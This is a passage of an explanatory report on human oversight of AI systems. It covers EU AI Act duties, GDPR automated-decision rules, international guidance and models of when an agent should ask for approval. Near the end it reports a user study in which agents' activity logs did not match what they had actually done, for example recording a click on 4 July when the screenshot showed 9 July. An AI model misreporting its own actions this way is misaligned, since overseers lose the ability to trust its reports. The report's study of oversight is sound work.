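A good design achieves little if a hospital assigns the system to someone who is untrained or not allowed to disagree with it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least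 six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Neither article mentions time. A radiologist with two hundred scans to read before noon may have the right competence, training and authority and still be unable to check them properly. "Necessary support" could include a manageable caseload, and that seems the better reading, since the authority to override is of little use to someone who has no time to form a view. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, and a hospital could cite that against this reading.

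Legislators have softened a more general duty to train staff. The Act originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy, not to guarantee any individual's level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so people who review high-risk systems will still need the training that the job demands.

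### Dates, guidelines and a draft standard

The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. Standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all late, and legislators concluded that keeping the date would raise costs too much. The new dates are as follows:

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
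|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for older systems, a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A CV-ranking tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. But few AI products go unchanged for long, so the exemption may have less effect in practice.

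The CT tool could get further relief. For high-risk products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where the product's own law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) appeared on 28 August, a month after the change, but still gives the old date of 2 August 2026. It also reports that employers will need to involve a qualified person whenever AI makes the final hiring decision. That overstates Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, not that they approve every decision.

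Official advice on how to comply is still incomplete. The Commission released draft guidelines in May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but they cover only whether a system is high-risk. In the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus gives it a mandate that covers both Article 14 and Article 26.

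Much of the detail will come from a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

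DIN's published contents list for the draft includes several topics that Article 14 leaves out, such as reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also has a heading on keeping reviewers independent in biometric identification.

The final version could come quickly because European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that key AI drafts could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Skipping the vote would give fewer people a say in a document that may settle, in practice, what "effective" oversight means. Even reading the draft costs at least €105.20 from DIN. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards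 for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

### When a human's involvement counts

Banks and employers have had to comply with the GDPR since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a study for the French data protection authority, lists three exceptions: the person has consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law provides for it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

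A human reviewer can take part before the decision, which keeps it outside Article 22, or step in afterwards because someone has objected. The first arrangement gives organisations a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

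In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company made a decision using another company's score. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for the data and reasoning behind the score. SCHUFA withheld the details of its method as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

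The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. On SCHUFA's view, only the bank had made a decision. This would have left a gap in applicants' protection, because SCHUFA could explain the decision but the bank could not.

The Court's decision concerns the scoring company. Barot reads the judgment as a finding that the bank employees' involvement was not meaningful, because they never contested the score, and this fits the Court's reasoning. Under the decision, the maker of a decision-support tool can fall under Article 22 because of how its customers behave, even if it never deals with an applicant and the tool's override button works.

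The Court did not set a rate of agreement above which a recruiter draws "strongly" on a score. Any such threshold would be hard to defend, because frequent agreement may only mean that the tool is accurate. Better evidence would be how long the recruiter spends on a file, whether the screen shows anything besides the score, and what the recruiter does when the score is plainly wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses these practical conditions in TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The hypothetical reviewer in the first section, who checked every case but lowered accuracy, could well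 fail this test.

TechDispatch offers no legal interpretation, so its definitions don't settle what Article 22 requires. Its list of flawed assumptions is still a good guide to where a defence might fail. One is that no automated decision-making takes place if a human supervises the system. Others are that reviewers have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means to override the system. Barot adds two pressures that a designer can't see on the screen. Very short deliberation leads people to follow the system closely, and if an organisation treats the algorithm as responsible for the decision, departing from it can seem risky to the employee.

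### From a legal duty to a screen

Spain's AI supervisory agency has tried to turn Article 14 into software features in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The guide uses two invented products as examples: an insulin pump whose doses a doctor validates, and a system that proposes how much state aid a family should receive.

For the clause on automation bias, AESIA suggests a *forced error mode*, a setting the provider builds in to make the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The deployer uses the results before launch, and again in training, to assess how well its staff can monitor the system. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because someone could act on a deliberate error in live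 use. This precaution is sensible, but it limits what the exercise can show, since doctors who know they are in a test may be more alert than they will be on a busy ward.

AESIA's guide turns the power to override into a step in the workflow. In its examples, a doctor must validate or adjust the next insulin dose before it is given, and a public official sets the final amount for each family. AESIA usually recommends that a person approve every action of a high-risk system, even in high volumes, and is wary of letting the system act before anyone reviews it. This goes further than Article 14, which requires measures in proportion to the risk. It is also hard to reconcile with real insulin pumps, some of which adjust the dose every few minutes. The draft European standard has a heading for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and such pumps seem to be among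 them.

The aid example combines several duties on one screen. The official sees the proposed amount, an explanation in ordinary language, how accurate the system's past predictions have been, and whether it has treated similar families alike. Families who are refused can learn why and what would have to be different for them to qualify. The official can change the amount before it becomes final. The system can also be deactivated at once, with a continuity plan so that families don't go without aid for long.

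The system records both the action it proposed and the official's final action, so a deployer can calculate how often officials override it. To find out whether those overrides were correct, the deployer also needs to establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases, because the logs alone don't include it.

### Can a legal duty make oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. In an earlier experiment by Green, which Barot describes, people who received an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the algorithm's performance or their own.

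Green worries that requiring ineffective oversight does more harm than wasting effort, because it makes faulty systems look acceptable. A government agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected, because a caseworker will check the results, and then blame the caseworker when the tool fails. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones". They protect the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects its driver. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could go ahead.

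The AI Act is less open to this objection than a policy that relies on oversight alone. Human review doesn't excuse a provider from the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and Article 14(2) particularly targets risks that persist despite them. Adding a reviewer doesn't lower a system's risk classification either. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies must also assess how they would affect fundamental rights and describe the oversight measures. This covers part of Green's first step, but not the demand for evidence or the public's approval.

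The objection still largely holds, however, because providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. A hiring tool can reach the market before anyone outside the company has checked whether reviewers catch its errors. The objection applies more directly to the GDPR, where adding a reviewer can remove the rights an applicant would have had under Article 22. The SCHUFA judgment limits this, but an applicant who suspects that the reviewer is a formality may have to complain or sue to find out.

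Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind that can't be inferred even from a clear mistake. A radiologist who confirms a false finding may have deferred to the tool, or may have looked carefully and misread the scan. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places this duty on the provider, although automation bias depends partly on the setting in which people use the tool, and the provider doesn't control a hospital's staffing or workload. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and propose that harmonised standards draw on current research into it.

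The problem of proof seems manageable, because an authority doesn't have to establish what a particular radiologist was thinking. It can ask the provider for the warnings, the training material and the results of tests with planted errors. Those results would show what share of wrong outputs the reviewers corrected and what share of right ones they made wrong. The draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that its drafters are moving toward such tests. The tests would also give Green some of the evidence he wants, although a provider that designs its own test has an interest in making the errors easy to spot.

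The division of responsibility is harder to fix. Article 26 gives deployers duties on training and support but doesn't specifically require them to counter automation bias. The provider's instructions could partly make up for this, because deployers must follow them. If the maker of the CT tool found that readers caught most planted errors at ten scans an hour but few at thirty, it could set a limit in the instructions, and a hospital that ignored the limit would arguably breach Article 26. But unless a standard requires such limits, few companies will want to be the first to tell customers that they must use the product slowly for it to work.

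## What international guidance says about user control

Outside EU law, most guidance on human oversight is voluntary, and the one treaty on the subject has not yet taken effect. Governments and standards bodies broadly agree that people should be able to overrule an AI system and that riskier uses need more oversight. They are much vaguer about how closely a reviewer should check each output, so designers and their customers mostly decide that themselves.

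### Which documents bind anyone

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, last revised it in May 2024. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to its principles.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, produced its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. They apply it voluntarily.

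The Council of Europe (2024) opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention's definition of an AI system is almost word for word the OECD's, so wording from a voluntary text can still become part of binding law.

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence can take effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council member states, according to a statement on the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a member state of the Council, had ratified it, so four more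 ratifications were needed, followed by a wait of at least three months.

Once in force, the convention will bind governments and apply directly only to public authorities and private companies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database records three choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's own principles to these companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

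Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 9241-110, last revised in 2020, covers all kinds of interactive systems. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. A certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, but does not by itself show that its reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that certification also gives no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

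ISO and its partner body IEC are also drafting a standard on human oversight itself, ISO/IEC 42105. Work began in August 2023, and the draft went to a ballot of national standards bodies on 24 November 2025. The German project page, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), still listed it as a draft at the end of May 2026. The final version will offer guidance and set no requirements, so it won't support a vendor's claim to be "certified to 42105".

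The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health is also voluntary, as is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026.

Since 2016, however, US law has exempted decision support for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January.

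### Sixty patients and one doctor

Suppose a hospital uses a tool each morning to rank 60 patients for urgent review, based on their latest vital signs, laboratory results and notes. The patients it rates as sickest go at the top. A senior doctor starts at 8:00 and works down the list, spending six minutes on each patient, and reaches the last one at 1:54 p.m.

One morning the tool ranks a patient with internal bleeding 52nd. If nobody changes the order, the doctor will see the patient at 1:06. No approval prompt will appear, because this is an error of omission.

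The guidance can be compared on who must be able to intervene, when, with what information, and how much checking is enough:

| Guidance | Who | When | Information | Amount of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Those who deploy or operate the system | Whenever it risks undue harm or misbehaves | Its abilities and limits, and the basis of an output where feasible | "Appropriate to the context" |
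| UNESCO | Individuals, and the public where appropriate | Before life-and-death or irreversible decisions | Enough transparency for the context | A human makes the final decision in those cases |
| Council of Europe | Each state decides; affected people can complain | Each state decides; remedies come afterwards | Enough for affected people to contest a decision | "Adequate", according to risk |
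| ISO 9241-110 | The user | During use | What the system is doing and what the user can do next | Not covered |
| NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | People the organisation assigns | The organisation decides | The organisation documents it | The organisation decides |
| WHO | Clinicians, with patients informed | Before a medical decision | What clinicians need for safe use | "Meaningful", according to risk |
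| FDA | The health professional | Before a clinical decision | The basis for the recommendation | Enough to avoid relying primarily on the tool |
| Singapore | People the organisation makes accountable | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | A request the reviewer can readily understand | At significant checkpoints |

### Who can move a patient up the list

A user can control an interface without controlling the decision it supports. Under ISO 9241-110, an interactive system is *controllable* if the user can direct the interaction, including its speed and sequence. A nurse using the ranking tool could sort the list by ward, undo a mistaken click, and stop the list from rearranging itself while she reads a patient's record. A hospital could provide all these useful features and still forbid the nurse to move a patient up the list.

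The standard also encourages designers to let users adapt the interface to their own needs. However, busy users may want to turn off approval prompts, which can weaken oversight, so designers have to decide which prompts users may turn off.

NIST deals with authority more directly. According to *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, an article from the compliance company Speeki, NIST's framework says that organisations should document roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. NIST also expects organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that performs badly.

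For the ranking tool, the hospital might let any nurse move a patient up, require a doctor's agreement to move one down, and name someone who can switch the tool off. It makes sense to be stricter about moving patients down because a missed bleed can kill, whereas a needless visit takes six minutes of the doctor's time. But if nurses move ten patients up from the bottom, everyone those patients pass waits an extra hour.

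The OECD's paragraph on safety calls for people to be able to override, repair or retire AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This works well for a tool that has started ranking everyone over 80 last, but it less clearly covers a generally good tool that has ranked one patient wrongly.

A broader principle in the same text could fill the gap. Under this principle, organisations should provide a "capacity for human agency and oversight". The 2019 version used the phrase "human determination" instead. The revision arguably weakened the principle, since a person can oversee a decision without making it, but it also extended the principle to misuse and to uses the developer never intended.

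Few of these documents describe patients as people who can intervene. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the US guidance covers only tools for health professionals. The Council of Europe goes furthest in letting affected people challenge decisions. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that affected people have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" it and can complain to an authority.

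The convention's remedy covers decisions "substantially informed by" AI, so it still applies when a human reviewer is really involved, unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. The patient in 52nd place could have grounds for a complaint even though a doctor was in charge of the list. The right is limited, however, by what remedies a country's other international obligations already require.

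UNESCO adds that it must always be possible to attribute legal and ethical responsibility for an AI system to people or existing legal entities. This prevents a hospital from blaming the software, but the hospital could still blame the nurse, who may have had neither the time nor the authority to change the order. The nurse would then be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

### Before the delay or after it

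UNESCO's Recommendation states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", a limit that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute includes in its summary of the document. UNESCO also wants a human to make the final determination on decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse. But it accepts that people may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts because it works well there, as long as the choice and the responsibility remain theirs.

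The hospital may have ceded a life-and-death decision to the ranking tool, even if a doctor decides every patient's treatment and the tool only suggests an order. For someone who is bleeding internally, the order may determine whether treatment comes in time. If nobody looks at the lower half of the list all morning, the tool has in practice made that decision. The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, perhaps in a disaster with far more casualties than staff, but ceding the decision is harder to defend on an ordinary day.

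WHO's 2021 guidance takes a similar position, based on patients' and clinicians' autonomy. It calls for humans to remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and for clinicians to be able to override an AI system. It also suggests that a system might offer several ranked options instead of a single answer. A doctor given ranked treatments for one patient still has to choose among them, but a doctor given a ranked list of 60 patients can simply follow it, which puts the tool's ranking into effect.

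A right to override the ranking is therefore useful only if somebody uses it early enough. A nurse who spots the mistake at 8:15 can still bring the doctor to the bedside, but a complaint or an audit comes after the patient has already lost five hours.

When such a tool becomes an agent, Singapore's framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Suppose the hospital lets it page the on-call team and cancel routine scans to free the scanner. A mistaken page wastes a few minutes and the team can ignore it, so the agent could reasonably page the team without asking. Cancelling a scan is riskier because the scan might have revealed a cancer. The software can restore the booking with one click, but that won't help if the patient has already gone home.

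Switching the agent off also takes some planning. ISO's technical specification on controllability (2024) covers the process and cost of transferring control between a system and a person, and uncertainty during the transfer. The draft standard on human oversight, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, extends this specification (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2025). If the ranking tool fails at 3 a.m., someone has to rank 60 patients by hand, and after a year of relying on the tool, the night staff may not have done this before. Without a plan for that work, being able to switch the tool off gives the hospital much less control than it appears to.

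### What the doctor must be able to see

The US test is the most detailed about what information software should provide. To qualify for the exemption, software must explain the basis for its recommendations well enough that health professionals don't have to rely primarily on them. According to the National Law Review, the 6 January version of FDA's guidance recommends that the software or its labelling explain the tool's purpose and its intended users and patients, identify the medical data it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the software provide relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown.

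That last item could have saved the patient in 52nd place. The screen might show that the tool used a 2 a.m. blood pressure reading and that this morning's blood test results are not back. A doctor who sees this has a reason to visit early, whereas a risk score of 0.08 alone looks reassuring.

The ranking tool would probably fail the US test however good its explanations were. It would certainly fail if it analysed a continuous feed from bedside monitors, because the FDA counts such repeated measurements as a "pattern", and software that analyses patterns or medical images remains a device. The CT tool fails too, because it analyses medical images. A ranking tool that used only single readings from the patient's record could avoid this problem, but time would still be an issue.

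In one FDA example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device that needs oversight. A list of who should see a doctor this morning looks much more like the 24-hour prediction.

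According to the National Law Review, FDA now considers both the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether users can review a recommendation independently. The reasoning on urgency is that people in a hurry can't do so. Covington points out that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are "time-critical". A company whose tool supports decisions made over two or three days has to guess whether the term applies or ask FDA.

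Congress has in effect let a clinician's review replace the regulator's, but only where the clinician has a fair chance to carry it out. Otherwise, the FDA can examine the software. The AI Act does not allow this substitution. The American approach has the advantage of giving companies a strong commercial reason to explain their software's recommendations.

The weakness of FDA's test is that it concerns whether professionals *can* review the basis for a recommendation. Many people who can check don't, or check and defer anyway. FDA discusses automation bias under this criterion but cites only one article, from 2004, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis. That is little evidence for a rule that determines an exemption, given how many experiments researchers have run since.

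The OECD and the Council of Europe focus more on the people a decision affects. Under the OECD's principles, these people should get plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, where this is feasible and useful, and should be able to challenge the output if it harms them. For example, a doctor using a ranked list of patients needs to know within seconds why a patient is low on it, while the patient's family may ask weeks later who put the patient there and whether anyone checked the ranking.

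To answer the family, the hospital has to keep the original ranking and every later change, with the time and author of each. The OECD covers this under traceability, which includes the data, processes and decisions behind a system's outputs. If the hospital stores only the final list, it can't tell whether the tool or a nurse ranked the patient wrongly.

Reviewers also need to know whether the system is working. ISO's specification on controllability calls this *state observability*. If the tool stopped receiving laboratory results at 4 a.m. but still displays a list at 8 a.m., each entry may look normal. A line at the top giving the time of the last update would reveal the fault more reliably than any explanation of an individual patient's score.

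### How much checking is enough

None of these documents quantifies how much oversight is needed. The OECD asks for safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". The Council of Europe requires "adequate" oversight, with measures that reflect the severity and probability of harm. WHO says oversight should be meaningful but may vary with risk. NIST refers organisations to their own policies.

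Three hospitals could follow this guidance in very different ways:

- At the first, a nurse spends ten seconds on a one-line summary of each patient before the list goes live. This takes ten minutes.
- The second has a doctor read all 60 records, at three minutes each, before anyone uses the list. The sickest patient waits until 11:00.
- At the third, the list goes live at 8:00, and a second clinician spends the next hour reading the records of the 20 lowest-ranked patients, starting from the bottom.

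Each hospital could call its checking appropriate, adequate and meaningful. The first hospital's check adds little because the nurse sees hardly anything beyond the tool's conclusion. The second hospital's check is the most thorough but may do more harm than the tool's errors would. The third hospital's check looks best because it focuses on cases where a sick patient would otherwise wait longest, and the hospital would open the misplaced patient's record at 8:24. It could still miss a patient in 35th place, whom the doctor wouldn't reach until 11:24.

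There are good reasons not to fix the amount of human review. Requiring a person to read every record would force every hospital to copy the second hospital, and a figure that suited this tool in 2026 might be wrong after its next update. Lawmakers can be specific, as the EU was when it required two people to separately confirm a biometric match, but that rule covers a narrow task in which reviewers answer the same yes-or-no question each time.

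Whoever sets the amount of review time usually has an interest in keeping it short. A vendor wants the tool to look fast, and a hospital buys it partly to save doctors' time. Because "appropriate" and "adequate" are such loose standards, either can settle on the first hospital's ten minutes and easily defend the choice. The documents are much firmer about requiring that a person be in a position to intervene than about giving that person enough time to do it well.

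Some international guidance calls for organisations to check whether their human oversight works. NIST's framework calls for them to assess their oversight processes as well as describe them. Singapore recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective, partly because people come to trust an agent that has been reliable. Under the Council of Europe convention, governments' measures must include monitoring for harm and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. But a government could satisfy the testing clause by testing only the system and not the people who review its outputs.

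NIST recommends assessing and documenting human oversight. A hospital could do this by placing some fictitious sick patients low on a practice list and recording how many its staff move up. If staff moved up three in ten, the hospital would still have to decide for itself whether that was good enough.

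## How often the system should ask for approval

As a first approximation, a programmer's check of an agent's command is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. The expected harm prevented is the chance of an error, times the harm the error would do, times the chance that the programmer catches it.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder that has no backup. There is a 2% chance that someone still needs the folder, and replacing it would take 600 minutes. The programmer notices half of all mistaken deletions, so a check saves 0.02 × 600 × 0.5 = 6 minutes on average, which is well worth the one minute it takes. The table applies the same rule to other actions, again with invented figures, and assumes that each check takes one minute and the reviewer catches half of the errors.

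| Action | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Average saving from a check | Worth a minute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 5% | 1 minute | 1.5 seconds | No |
| Delete a folder that has a backup | 2% | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | No |
| Delete a folder that has no backup | 2% | 600 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Email new prices to 2,000 customers | 0.5% | 3,000 minutes | 7.5 minutes | Yes |

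The email is the one most worth checking, even though it is the least likely of the four to be wrong. Error rates in the table differ by a factor of ten and harms by a factor of 3,000, so where the agent should stop for approval depends mostly on the harm.

### Refining the rule

Reviewers also refuse actions that were right. As in the first section, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors corrected and *f* the share of its right answers spoiled. If an error costs *H*, a wrong refusal costs *W* and the check itself costs *K*, checking pays when

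(1 − *a*) × *c* × *H* > *K* + *a* × *f* × *W*

If the programmer wrongly refuses 5% of good deletions and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, a check takes about half a minute more on average. A check is still worthwhile for the folder without a backup, but for the folder with a backup, wrong refusals alone waste ten times as much time as the check saves.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) expresses the rule as a threshold. Review is better than immediate acceptance only if the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *K*/*H*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review. If the programmer misses half of the mistaken deletions, *r* is 1%, and the threshold is 98.8% for the folder without a backup and 79% for the folder with one. The agent is 98% likely to be right about either folder, so it should ask only about the one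 without a backup. A single setting such as "ask me when you are less than 95% sure" would make it ask about both folders or neither.

A check is also worth less if a later step might ruin the work. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) model AI agents that pass work to one another. They arrive at the same rule with one more factor, the chance that the next agent doesn't ruin the work. If the next agent ruins it 30% of the time, the check is worth 30% less. They tested the rule only in simulations built on the model's assumptions.

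A reviewer can check part of a draft instead of all or none of it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI drafts under instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it was better than no check when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted defects, about twice as many as a random lookup would. At that catch rate, checking only the most suspicious line is the best use of time when between about 1.6% and 5.9% of drafts are wrong. Below that range it is better to skip the check, and above it a full check is better. The catch rates come from 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and human reviewers may be worse at guessing where to look.

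A check also takes up more than the reviewer's own time, because other people have to wait for it. If a radiologist spends five extra minutes on one scan while 30 patients wait, the patients together wait an extra 150 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) values a reviewer's time by the delay it causes to other work, and finds that a draft whose risk falls below a certain threshold should get no review. The threshold rises when the queue is more congested.

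### Actions that can't be undone

A backup cut the harm of a wrong deletion from 600 minutes to 5. Reversibility also affects when a check can help. A programmer can review reversible changes at the end of the day and still fix them, but has to check an irreversible action before it happens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility first among five criteria for deciding when to interrupt an agent. Under its policy, deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always need approval, while reading files and searching the web generally don't. The other criteria are whether the action affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how expensive the action is, and whether the agent has done it before in this setting.

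A system doesn't always need to ask for approval before an action that can't be undone. An appointment reminder can't be unsent, but a wrong one does little harm, and a clinic that approves 200 of them a day is wasting someone's attention. It is also a mistake to rely too much on an undo button, as in the earlier example of the cancelled scan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a more workable rule: the designer must explicitly choose a kind of oversight for money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages, but the choice can differ for each.

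Designers can often make an action reversible instead of asking the user to approve it. An agent that moves files to a trash folder for 30 days, or leaves an email as a draft, needs far fewer approval prompts than one that deletes files and sends emails.

The idea of calculating when to ask goes back at least to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. This gives two thresholds. Suppose, with invented values, that the options are worth the following to the user:

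| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |

The program should do nothing below a probability of 25%, ask between 25% and 89%, and act above 89%. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unneeded question is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 86%. If the action is a deletion instead of a calendar task, so that an unwanted action is worth −10, and questions keep their original value, the program should act without asking only if it is more than 99% sure.

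*Value of Information* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents, weighing what an answer would add against the burden of asking. Both approaches depend on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

Asking for approval also assumes that the answer is reliable enough to act on. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that can act on a remembered fact, verify it first, or decline to act. If the check is unreliable enough and the stakes are high enough, no result would justify acting, so checking is pointless. The same reasoning applies to a human reviewer. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong, and the reviewer correctly judges 80% of the right proposals and 80% of the wrong ones. An approved proposal then has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. If a wrong action would do more than 37 times the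 harm of not acting, the agent shouldn't go ahead even with approval.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused high-risk tasks.

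### Where to stop in a long task

An agent's early mistake can spoil everything it does afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the burden of reviewing an action is three times the harm expected from not reviewing it. If each action is considered separately, none is worth reviewing. But if errors can spread from one unreviewed action to the next, reviewing about a fifth of the actions minimizes the combined burden and harm. The model is conceptual, its numbers are assumptions, and it doesn't show which actions to review.

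In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where in a task to place checks. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking soup in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant complained that by then the agent had wasted time on something far from the original request. Another would rather do the task alone than check every step.

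In the most common error, the agent's list of activities didn't match what it had done. The list might record a click on 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July.

People dealt with errors in much the same way across tasks. They *confirmed* an error by comparing the last screen with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by going back to the beginning and reading forward until they found the first bad step. Then they *corrected* the agent by explaining the mistake, and waited while it *redid* that step and everything after it. The exceptions were two participants who knew Overcooked well and went straight to the likely problem, and two invoice trials in which people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.

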